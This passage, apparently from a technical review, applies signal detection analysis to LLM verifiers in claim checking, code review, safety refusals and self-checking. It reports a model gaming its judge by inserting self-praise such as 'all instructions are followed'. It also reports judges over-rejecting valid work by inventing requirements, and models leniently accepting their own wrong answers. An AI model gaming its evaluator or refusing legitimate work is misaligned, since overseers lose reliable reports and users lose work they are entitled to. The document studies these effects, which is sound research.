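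So a shared curve is plausible for Gemini and Sonnet but not for all eight models. Sonnet also contributes only one point, because only Gemini received the decomposition prompts. A stronger model might gain more from writing a list because it can judge the items better, or gain less because it already checks them.

Charts are much harder for all three stronger models. GPT-5.4 has a d′ of 1.31 on charts, Sonnet 1.02 and Gemini 0.96. Mislabelled claims may explain some of this difficulty. Several of the published percentages, including Sonnet's 83.1% rejection rate, can't be calculated from the 180 false claims that passed validation, but they can be from the 213 that GPT-5-mini originally wrote. If the chart results include claims that the validator discarded, some of those claims may not be false, which would make every model's d′ too low.

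The assumption of equal widths also matters here. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested it on three small models answering factual questions, using each model's probability for its own answer as the score. Equal widths would give a line with a slope of 1 when z(correct acceptance rate) is plotted against z(false acceptance rate). The slopes were mostly between 0.5 and 0.85, because the scores of correct answers varied more than those of wrong ones.

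Suppose the slope for judging claims were 0.6. A curve through Gemini's result would then put the acceptance rate for supported claims at 79% at Sonnet's false acceptance rate, and d′ at that point would be 1.90 instead of 1.73. Two judges on the same curve could therefore have different values of d′, and Sonnet would fall slightly below Gemini's curve, though still within sampling error. A single pair of rates isn't enough to estimate the slope, which would take graded scores or several prompts for each model.

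### Stricter verdicts in code review

Code review is a clearer case of a longer prompt making a model stricter. Jin and Chen asked five models whether programs met their written requirements. Their direct prompt required only a yes or no, while their full prompt also required an explanation and a corrected program after a "no".

The table compares the direct prompt with the full one on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The values of d′ are calculated from the published error rates.

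| Model | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% | 2.55 → 2.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% → 36.0% | 2.4% → 0.6% | 2.55 → 2.72 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 34.1% | 8.5% → 5.5% | 2.00 → 1.98 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 4.9% | 1.83 → 1.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.1% | 0.76 → 0.53 |

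All five models became stricter, and d′ fell slightly for four of them. The values for GPT-4o are uncertain because it had no false acceptances in 164 programs, and z has no finite value at 0%. The table uses the usual correction throughout, adding half an acceptance to each count and one program to each total. GPT-4o's true false acceptance rate could still be almost 2%, which would put d′ at about 1.5, or it could be close to zero, which would make d′ much higher. The results give no sign of a general improvement, but they can't show exactly how GPT-4o's discriminability changed.

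The full prompt asks for the verdict first and never asks the model to list the requirements, so it isn't a decomposition prompt. The explanation comes too late to help the model reach its visible verdict, although the model reads all the instructions before it answers. Because the later steps apply only when the answer is no, the model may infer that its job is to find faults. In 14.1% of the explanations for rejecting correct programs, the main reason was a requirement that the task didn't contain.

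The effect also depends on the model and the wording. An intermediate prompt, which asked for a verdict and a brief explanation but no correction, raised GPT-4o's false rejection rate to 58.5%. The same prompt made Mistral Small more lenient. It accepted 14.6% of the faulty programs, up from 6.7%, and rejected slightly fewer of the correct ones.

On MBPP, a larger set of programming tasks, the full prompt cut GPT-4o's false acceptances from 19 to nearly none but raised its false rejections from 184 to 451. GPT-4o rejected about 14 additional correct programs for each faulty one it stopped accepting. Jin and Chen conclude that the best prompt depends on how harmful each type of error is.

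### Other changes that mostly move the threshold

Several studies from 2026 directly separate the threshold from d′. In one of them, *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account of how another model had supposedly checked them. The detailed accounts went through the requirements one at a time and declared each one satisfied, which is the closest any of these studies comes to a completed list of subclaims.

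The reviewers caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations with or without these accounts. But false rejections of good recommendations rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one, and overall accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Although d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66, it is imprecise with so few missed errors, so the rise doesn't show a real improvement. The increase in false rejections varied widely between reviewers. Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model, went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to 96% with the most elaborate account, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 22% to 30%.

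Some of the strictness came from how the evidence was presented. The reviews initially didn't name the restaurants they described, and adding the names cut the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds. About half of the remaining false rejections cited a lack of positive confirmation for some requirement. These rejections follow the closed-world rule, and they show how a list of requirements can lead a judge to treat "not confirmed" as "wrong".

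*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) found the same pattern in a different task, refusing unsafe requests while answering safe ones. The study tested 13 models and varied the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. More explicit instructions made the models more willing to refuse, and instructions that also specified what to do in uncertain cases made them more willing still. The average d′ barely changed, at 2.36 for vague instructions, 2.35 for explicit ones and 2.41 for those covering uncertain cases.

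The subject of the instructions affected d′ somewhat. It averaged 2.46 with prompts that told models to answer directly when possible and 2.25 with prompts that told them to rely on evidence, so asking for evidence didn't make the models better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. d′ varied much more between models, from about 1 to 4, although the highest value came from one of three models tested on only 28 to 30 requests.

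Moving the threshold can still be useful. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three models check solutions to mathematics problems. When the conversation already included a check and repair of another solution, the models wrongly flagged fewer correct solutions but missed slightly more faulty ones. The average of their accuracy on correct solutions and their accuracy on faulty ones rose in all 15 combinations of model and wording, clearly in 6. Greater leniency helped because the models had been too ready to find faults.

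The criterion shifted in all 15 combinations, and statistically clearly in 13. The change in d′ was positive in 13 but statistically clear in none. Mazaheri and Mazaheri caution that this comparison favours the criterion. Since d′ is the difference between two z values and *c* is half their sum, the sampling error of d′ is twice as large as that of *c* when the two groups of items are independent. A study can therefore easily detect a shift in the criterion and miss a change in d′ of similar size.

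Instructions can also change more than the criterion. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether AI had written a text, under instructions meant to make them more or less willing to answer "AI". In the 14 comparisons where no condition was close to its limit, the criterion changed reliably every time and d′ changed in 3. Cacioli found that a prompt asking for caution lowered discriminability by 0.11 to 0.25 in two small models and barely moved their criterion. An instruction to be careful can therefore make a model worse at telling right from wrong, as well as stricter.

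In Cacioli's experiment, raising the temperature also changed both the threshold and how well the scores separated correct answers from wrong ones. The separation improved even as the models answered fewer questions correctly, so better separation doesn't mean that a model knows more.

### Choosing a threshold

If a prompt mainly moves the threshold, the practical question is which threshold suits the task. The answer depends on the cost of each kind of error and on how many claims are false. Let *q* be the share of false claims, *A* the cost of a false acceptance and *R* the cost of a false rejection. The average cost per claim is:

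*qA* × (false acceptance rate) + (1 − *q*)*R* × (false rejection rate)

In this example, a false acceptance counts as a loss of 5 units and a false rejection as a loss of 1. The table gives the total loss when the judge with a d′ of 1.73 judges 1,000 claims at each of the four thresholds from the first table.

| Threshold | Supported / unsupported claims accepted | Cost if 100 claims are false | Cost if 500 claims are false |
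|---|---|---|---|
| Very lenient | 95% / 47% | 280 | 1,200 |
| Lenient | 86% / 26% | 256 | 720 |
| Strict | 75% / 15% | 300 | 500 |
| Very strict | 60% / 7% | 395 | 375 |

For example, with 100 false claims and 900 supported ones, the judge at the lenient threshold accepts 26 of the false claims, for a penalty of 130, and rejects 126 of the supported ones, for a penalty of 126. The total of 256 is the lowest of the four options when a tenth of the claims are false. When half are false, the very strict threshold has about half the total penalty of the lenient one. A prompt chosen on a benchmark where half or more of the claims are false could therefore be much too strict for ordinary use.

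The best threshold doesn't have to be one of these four. Under the assumption of equal widths, it is:

*c* = ln[*qA* / ((1 − *q*)*R*)] / d′

With 100 false claims, the ratio in square brackets is 0.1 × 5 / (0.9 × 1), or about 0.56, so *c* is −0.34. The judge should then accept about 89% of supported claims and 30% of false ones, for a total loss of 253. With 500 false claims, the ratio is 5 and *c* is 0.93. Under the same error weights, the judge minimizes its loss, at about 354, by accepting only 47% of supported claims and 4% of false ones.

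A better judge would help more in that situation. A judge with GPT-5.4's d′ of 2.06, and a threshold adjusted to match, would reduce the cost from about 354 to 289 and could accept 60% of supported claims instead of 47%.

The same calculation shows when a stricter procedure is worth using. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, going from no account to a detailed one reduced missed errors from 1.4% to zero and raised false rejections from 39% to 60%. If half of the recommendations are wrong, the detailed account is worthwhile only when a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false rejection. If a tenth are wrong, there are nine good recommendations for every bad one, so a missed error would have to do at least 135 times as much harm.

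Someone choosing among the five prompts for judging claims would need to run each one on labelled claims like those they expect to receive, measure both error rates, and enter into the formula how much each kind of mistake matters to them. They would also need to measure results separately for errors in the claims that are easier or harder to detect, because a threshold that works for altered numbers may let through too many relational errors.

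Telling a model how many claims are likely to be false does not replace these measurements. In *Represented but misread*, models that had not yet gone through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions, were told what share of the texts AI had written. Their judgments moved in the right direction, but by only 6–51% of the full adjustment for that share.

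## What helps where the prompt does not

A decomposition prompt tells a model to look at every part of a claim but gives it no new information or skill. Raising d′ probably requires adding one or the other. Which one a model needs depends on whether it fails to find the relevant facts or to combine them.

### Finding facts and combining them

Liu and colleagues tested this by giving eight models parts of the reasoning graphs behind the adversarial negatives, along with the original evidence.

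| Added material | Trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | No clear change | Slight gain | Loss |
| Observations and context statements | Better than observations alone | Better than observations alone | Better than observations alone |
| Whole graph, with interpretations | Near the maximum | Near the maximum | About the same as with no graph |

Most of the improvement came from statements about how the facts fit together, not from the observations, which would have supplied facts the models had missed. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that models struggle to combine facts rather than to find them. They suggest that, on charts, the written descriptions interfered with reading the image.

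The last condition nearly supplies the answer, though. Each false claim comes from a false version of one statement in the upper layers, and the whole graph contains the true version, so the model only has to notice that two sentences conflict. In the chart example, even the context layer includes a warning against generalising from noise level 3.

The observations may also have been the wrong facts to give. They were written under instructions to give facts "related to or directly supporting the claim", meaning the original true claim. In the chart example, they cover the axes and the scores at level 3, but not the scores at any other level, so they wouldn't help a model that hadn't read the rest of the chart. The trial example is a fairer test, because its observations include the line about Japanese women.

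The experiment makes it plausible that models have trouble combining facts, but it doesn't rule out trouble finding them. It also can't show whether the extra material raises d′, because the results cover only adversarial negatives, and a model might also reject more supported claims when it reads a page of extra statements. A better version would include supported claims and report observed scores at all nine noise levels.

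### Checking the order of events

If combining facts is the problem, a system can check the combination as a separate step. Zheng and colleagues built DoveScore to check one relation between facts, the order of events. They tested it on MontageLie, where the false texts contain true events in the wrong order.

DoveScore first splits a text into events, such as a resignation, and descriptive facts, such as octopuses having three hearts. It checks each item against the source. It then lists the correct events twice, in the order the source gives and in the order the text gives, and counts the pairs that are reversed. The final score is:

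α × *E* × *O* + (1 − α) × *D*

Here *E* is the share of events that are correct, *D* is the share of descriptive facts that are correct, *O* is the share of event pairs in the right order, and α is the share of all items that are events. In the impeachment example, reversing the two events makes *O* zero, so the false version scores zero even though both events happened.

The table gives the AUC of three methods, all using GPT-4o-mini.

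| Event pairs out of order | Separate facts (FActScore) | Whole text at once | DoveScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–90% | 50.9 | 68.8 | 69.1 |
| 55–65% | 51.1 | 66.4 | 68.3 |
| 30–40% | 50.2 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| 5–15% | 49.7 | 58.6 | 57.9 |
| Average | 50.5 | 64.2 | 65.3 |

AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the gain over FActScore is a real improvement in telling true texts from false ones. Under the equal-width assumption, d′ rises from about 0 to 0.56. But the same model reaches about 0.52 by reading the whole text. Checking the order therefore mostly restores information lost by splitting the text, and its one-point AUC advantage over reading the whole text could be chance.

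The formula partly explains why small changes are hard to catch. If a text has ten events and swaps two neighbouring ones, only 1 of the 45 pairs is wrong, so *O* is 0.98. If the checker wrongly fails one event in a true text of the same length, that text gets 0.90 and ranks below the false one. Rejecting any text with a reversed pair would fix this, but it would also reject a true text whenever the model sorted its events wrongly. Zheng and colleagues say the sorting step most needs work.

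The only relation DoveScore checks is the order of events, so it misses a false claim that one event caused another if the text gives their order correctly. The claim about most noise levels contains no events to sort, so it would need a different check. A system built this way needs a separate check for each kind of relation, and a model still has to identify which relations a claim contains.

### Running the program

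A reviewer of computer programs can get evidence that doesn't depend on a model's reading. Prompts that asked for an explanation and a correction had led models reviewing code to reject many correct programs. Jin and Chen used the proposed corrections to catch those mistakes. Their filter acts only when the model rejects a program and supplies a corrected version. It runs both versions on the benchmark's reference tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description.

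| Original program | Proposed correction | What happens to the rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes with the same outputs | The filter reverses it |
| Passes | Fails | The filter reverses it |
| Fails | Passes | It stands |
| Fails | Fails | The filter uses only the benchmark's tests and lets the model try again up to twice; if that settles nothing, the rejection stands |

The next table shows results on HumanEval before and after the filter. The starting figures differ slightly from those in the earlier comparison of prompts because they come from a different run. d′ is calculated from the published rates, with the same correction for zero counts as before.

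| Model | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% → 23.2% | 0% → 1.8% | 2.20 → 2.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0% → 8.7% | 1.9% → 3.1% | 2.12 → 3.17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% → 5.8% | 7.8% → 6.4% | 2.07 → 3.05 |
| Mistral Small | 50.0% → 16.5% | 3.7% → 5.5% | 1.76 → 2.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3% → 27.4% | 4.9% → 6.1% | 0.71 → 2.12 |

A change of threshold can't explain these results. If Claude had become more lenient without any gain in d′, it would have accepted about 22% of the faulty programs, not 3.1%, when it accepted 91% of the correct ones. Averaged over the five models, the filter also reduced false rejections from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs, a set of 40 short programs. On QuixBugs, four of the models each accepted one more faulty program.

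Gemini's false acceptances on HumanEval fell slightly, even though the filter never re-examines a program the model accepted. The two runs must have differed in some other way, so small changes in the table deserve little weight.

The more serious problem is that the filter uses the benchmark's own reference tests, which a correct program should pass by design. Anyone who had such tests could run them on every program and wouldn't need the model's verdict. In ordinary code review, the filter might have only the tests that GPT-4o writes, and the published results don't show how much of the gain comes from each set. Even with the reference tests, GPT-4o rejected 23.2% of the correct programs, perhaps because some of the generated tests checked for things the task didn't require.

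*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that failing a sound test is reliable evidence of a fault, but passing every available test doesn't certify a program. When a language model does the checking, even a failure isn't reliable evidence, because the model may reject something valid.

Some claims allow a similar approach. For the claim about TVmax, a program could find the best model in each attention setting and report that one setting has no TVmax model. For the chart, it could compare nine pairs of scores. A person or model would still have to read the scores correctly and translate the claim into the right calculation.

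### Checking each objection before rejecting

When no program can determine whether a claim is true, it may help to divide the model's work differently. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that checking a specific objection is easier than finding one. Its system, OSVerify, judges mathematical solutions in two stages.

In the first stage, a model splits the solution in two and then splits each half again, where sensible. It looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in each part, with the full problem and solution always in view. In the second stage, a validator judges each proposed error 16 times, deciding whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The score is the highest share of "serious" judgments for any one error, and the system rejects the solution if it reaches a threshold.

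Nie and colleagues compare methods by how many wrong solutions they reject while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. This largely removes the problem of different thresholds. Voting, the simpler method in the table, counts how many of 16 verdicts on the whole solution are rejections. All the results use gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Test set | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
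|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100, competition problems | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify, competition problems | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval, research problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

If the false rejection rate is exactly 5% and the equal-width assumption holds, switching from voting to untrained OSVerify on the research problems raises d′ from about 1.3 to 1.8. With GPT-5-mini, the rejection rate rose by 24.8 points on Putnam100, 17.4 on FirstProof-Eval and only 2.8 on Hard2Verify. On the research problems, OSVerify also did better when both methods used the same number of tokens, so extra computation doesn't explain its advantage there. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they used for evaluation.

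Of the remedies that need neither a reference answer nor an outside test, this one has the best evidence of raising d′. It resembles a decomposition prompt with separate checking, but the model lists possible errors instead of subclaims and confirms each error before rejecting the claim because of it. The confirmation step guards against mistaken failures, which add up when every subclaim must pass.

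However, the test used mathematical solutions, and the method may work less well on claims about evidence. For the chart claim, the first stage might output the objection that the gap at level 3 isn't typical. The validator would then have a specific comparison to make, but it would still have to read the chart correctly.

In a practical trial with stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in each of 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main results held after corrections. The system can therefore catch errors that earlier checks missed, but d′ also depends on how often it flags sound work as wrong.

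### Training a verifier

Training could in principle teach a model to combine facts. Liu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, using both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, and reinforcement learning. They report that training on compositional examples made the model reject more claims of all kinds instead of reasoning better, but they give no figures from which to calculate the change in d′. They attribute the result to most training tasks rewarding a model for finding any supporting evidence, which gives it little practice at checking that every part of a claim has support.

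*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) describes a verifier with 7 billion parameters that, after training, reached an AUC of about 0.919 on hard geometry problems, compared with 0.807 for an untrained model with 32 billion parameters. Under the equal-width assumption, these correspond to d′ values of about 2.0 and 1.2, so the trained model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just stricter.

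The choice of training examples mattered a lot. On the hard problems, taking the most common answer was right 42.9% of the time. A verifier trained only on easy and medium problems raised this to 46.2%, and adding hard problems to the training data raised it to 53.4%. A verifier trained only on standard negatives might likewise learn little about adversarial ones. But Liu and colleagues did train on compositional examples, so hard examples alone don't guarantee success. Geometry answers may be easier to label correctly than claims about charts.

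Nie and colleagues also trained OSVerify's validator. Training added 19.2 points on Putnam100 and 4.3 on the research problems, but lowered the score on Hard2Verify by 1.5. They explain the Hard2Verify result by saying that the first stage had already missed the remaining errors, so a better validator couldn't help.

Another possible cause of the large gain on Putnam100 is that the validator learned to recognise what a valid solution looks like, rather than to judge the error in front of it. The valid solutions there are official ones, while AI models wrote the invalid ones. In the training data, errors from valid solutions were all labelled "not serious" and errors from invalid solutions were all labelled "serious". On Hard2Verify, where models wrote both kinds of solution, training brought no gain.

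Training on individual constraints comes closest to what a decomposition prompt needs. He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected expert judgments of whether each response met each criterion in *AdvancedIF*, a benchmark of complex instructions. They trained Llama 4 Maverick to reproduce these judgments, first by having it imitate them and then by rewarding it for each match. Its F1 score for agreement with the experts rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.

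He and colleagues don't report the two error rates, and F1 can change a lot without any change in d′. The judge in the earlier example has a d′ of 1.73. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, its F1 for catching them is 0.34 at the very strict threshold and 0.54 at the very lenient one. A gain of 0.21 could therefore come from a better threshold, better discrimination or both.

Some other evidence suggests that the training helped. When He and colleagues used the untrained judge to reward another model, that model learned to mislead the judge by adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The trained verifier was harder to mislead this way. But they also added a criterion against such self-praise, and they give examples rather than rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

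A trained verifier may also lose accuracy when the kind of text it checks changes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, cites one that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. The same verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Average accuracy on a fixed test set can hide both weaknesses.

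Such results would be easier to interpret if researchers published both error rates or set thresholds fairly before comparing verifiers. *FactCG* (2025), which trains fact-checkers on claims that connect several facts, tunes each model's threshold on separate validation data. This prevents a model from looking better just because its default threshold suits the test.

### Models that check their own answers

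A model can also apply the closed-world rule to its own work, accepting an answer only if every part has support. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review its own answers, and counted a rejection as valid only if the model also identified the actual mistake. Telling the model to follow the rule raised F1 from 0.218 to 0.262 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 0.287 to 0.347 on mathematics problems from the AIME.

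Most of this gain may come from rejecting more answers. On GPQA, rejections rose from 101 to 118. If the model had rejected 17 more answers in the same proportions as before, F1 would have risen to about 0.245, which is 60% of the improvement. The same calculation for AIME gives 0.317, or half the improvement. The rest is about two more correctly explained rejections on GPQA and four on AIME, which could be chance. The d′ values calculated earlier also show no clear change.

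With the stricter prompt, the model rejected 30 of 69 correct answers on GPQA, up from 26 with the baseline prompt, and 8 of 27 on AIME, up from 6. These error rates are high, but most of the rejections would have occurred with the baseline prompt too. Liu and colleagues cite 94 "false positives" on GPQA and 101 on AIME as a sign that the stricter prompt rejects too many correct answers, but those totals include wrong answers that the model rejected for the wrong reason.

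A model may also be a poor judge of its own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and which model wrote the answer. This comparison included only wrong answers, so it can't show whether a model repeats its mistakes when checking or favours all its own answers, right or wrong. Using a different model as the judge would avoid either problem, though two models can miss the same errors.

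Small models vary in how well they check themselves. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), which compares models by AUROC, found that self-checking improved with size within the Qwen family, but not consistently in other families.

Training can make self-checking less wasteful. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer a factual question, ask themselves a related one, answer the original again and abstain if the two answers disagree. The training examples included wrong answers, so the researchers excluded these from what the models learned to reproduce.

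The table compares VeriFY with two other methods on trivia questions, using Google's Gemma-2-9B. Knowledge probing trains a model to refuse to answer questions it previously got wrong. Self-consistency needs no training and refuses when repeated answers disagree. A refusal is unnecessary if the original model had the right answer. For d′, answering counts as accepting and refusing as rejecting.

| Method | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Unnecessary refusals | d′ |
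|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | – | – |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% | 1.44 |
| Self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 4.4% | 1.52 |
| VeriFY | 74.3% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.64 |

VeriFY keeps many more correct answers than knowledge probing, but much of that difference comes from a more lenient threshold. The gain in d′ is only about 0.2 and is inconsistent across comparisons. With Qwen2.5-7B, VeriFY and self-consistency have almost the same d′, at 1.71 and 1.72. The models also answered short questions from memory, so the results don't show whether trained self-checking would help a model notice that one part of a long claim goes beyond the evidence.
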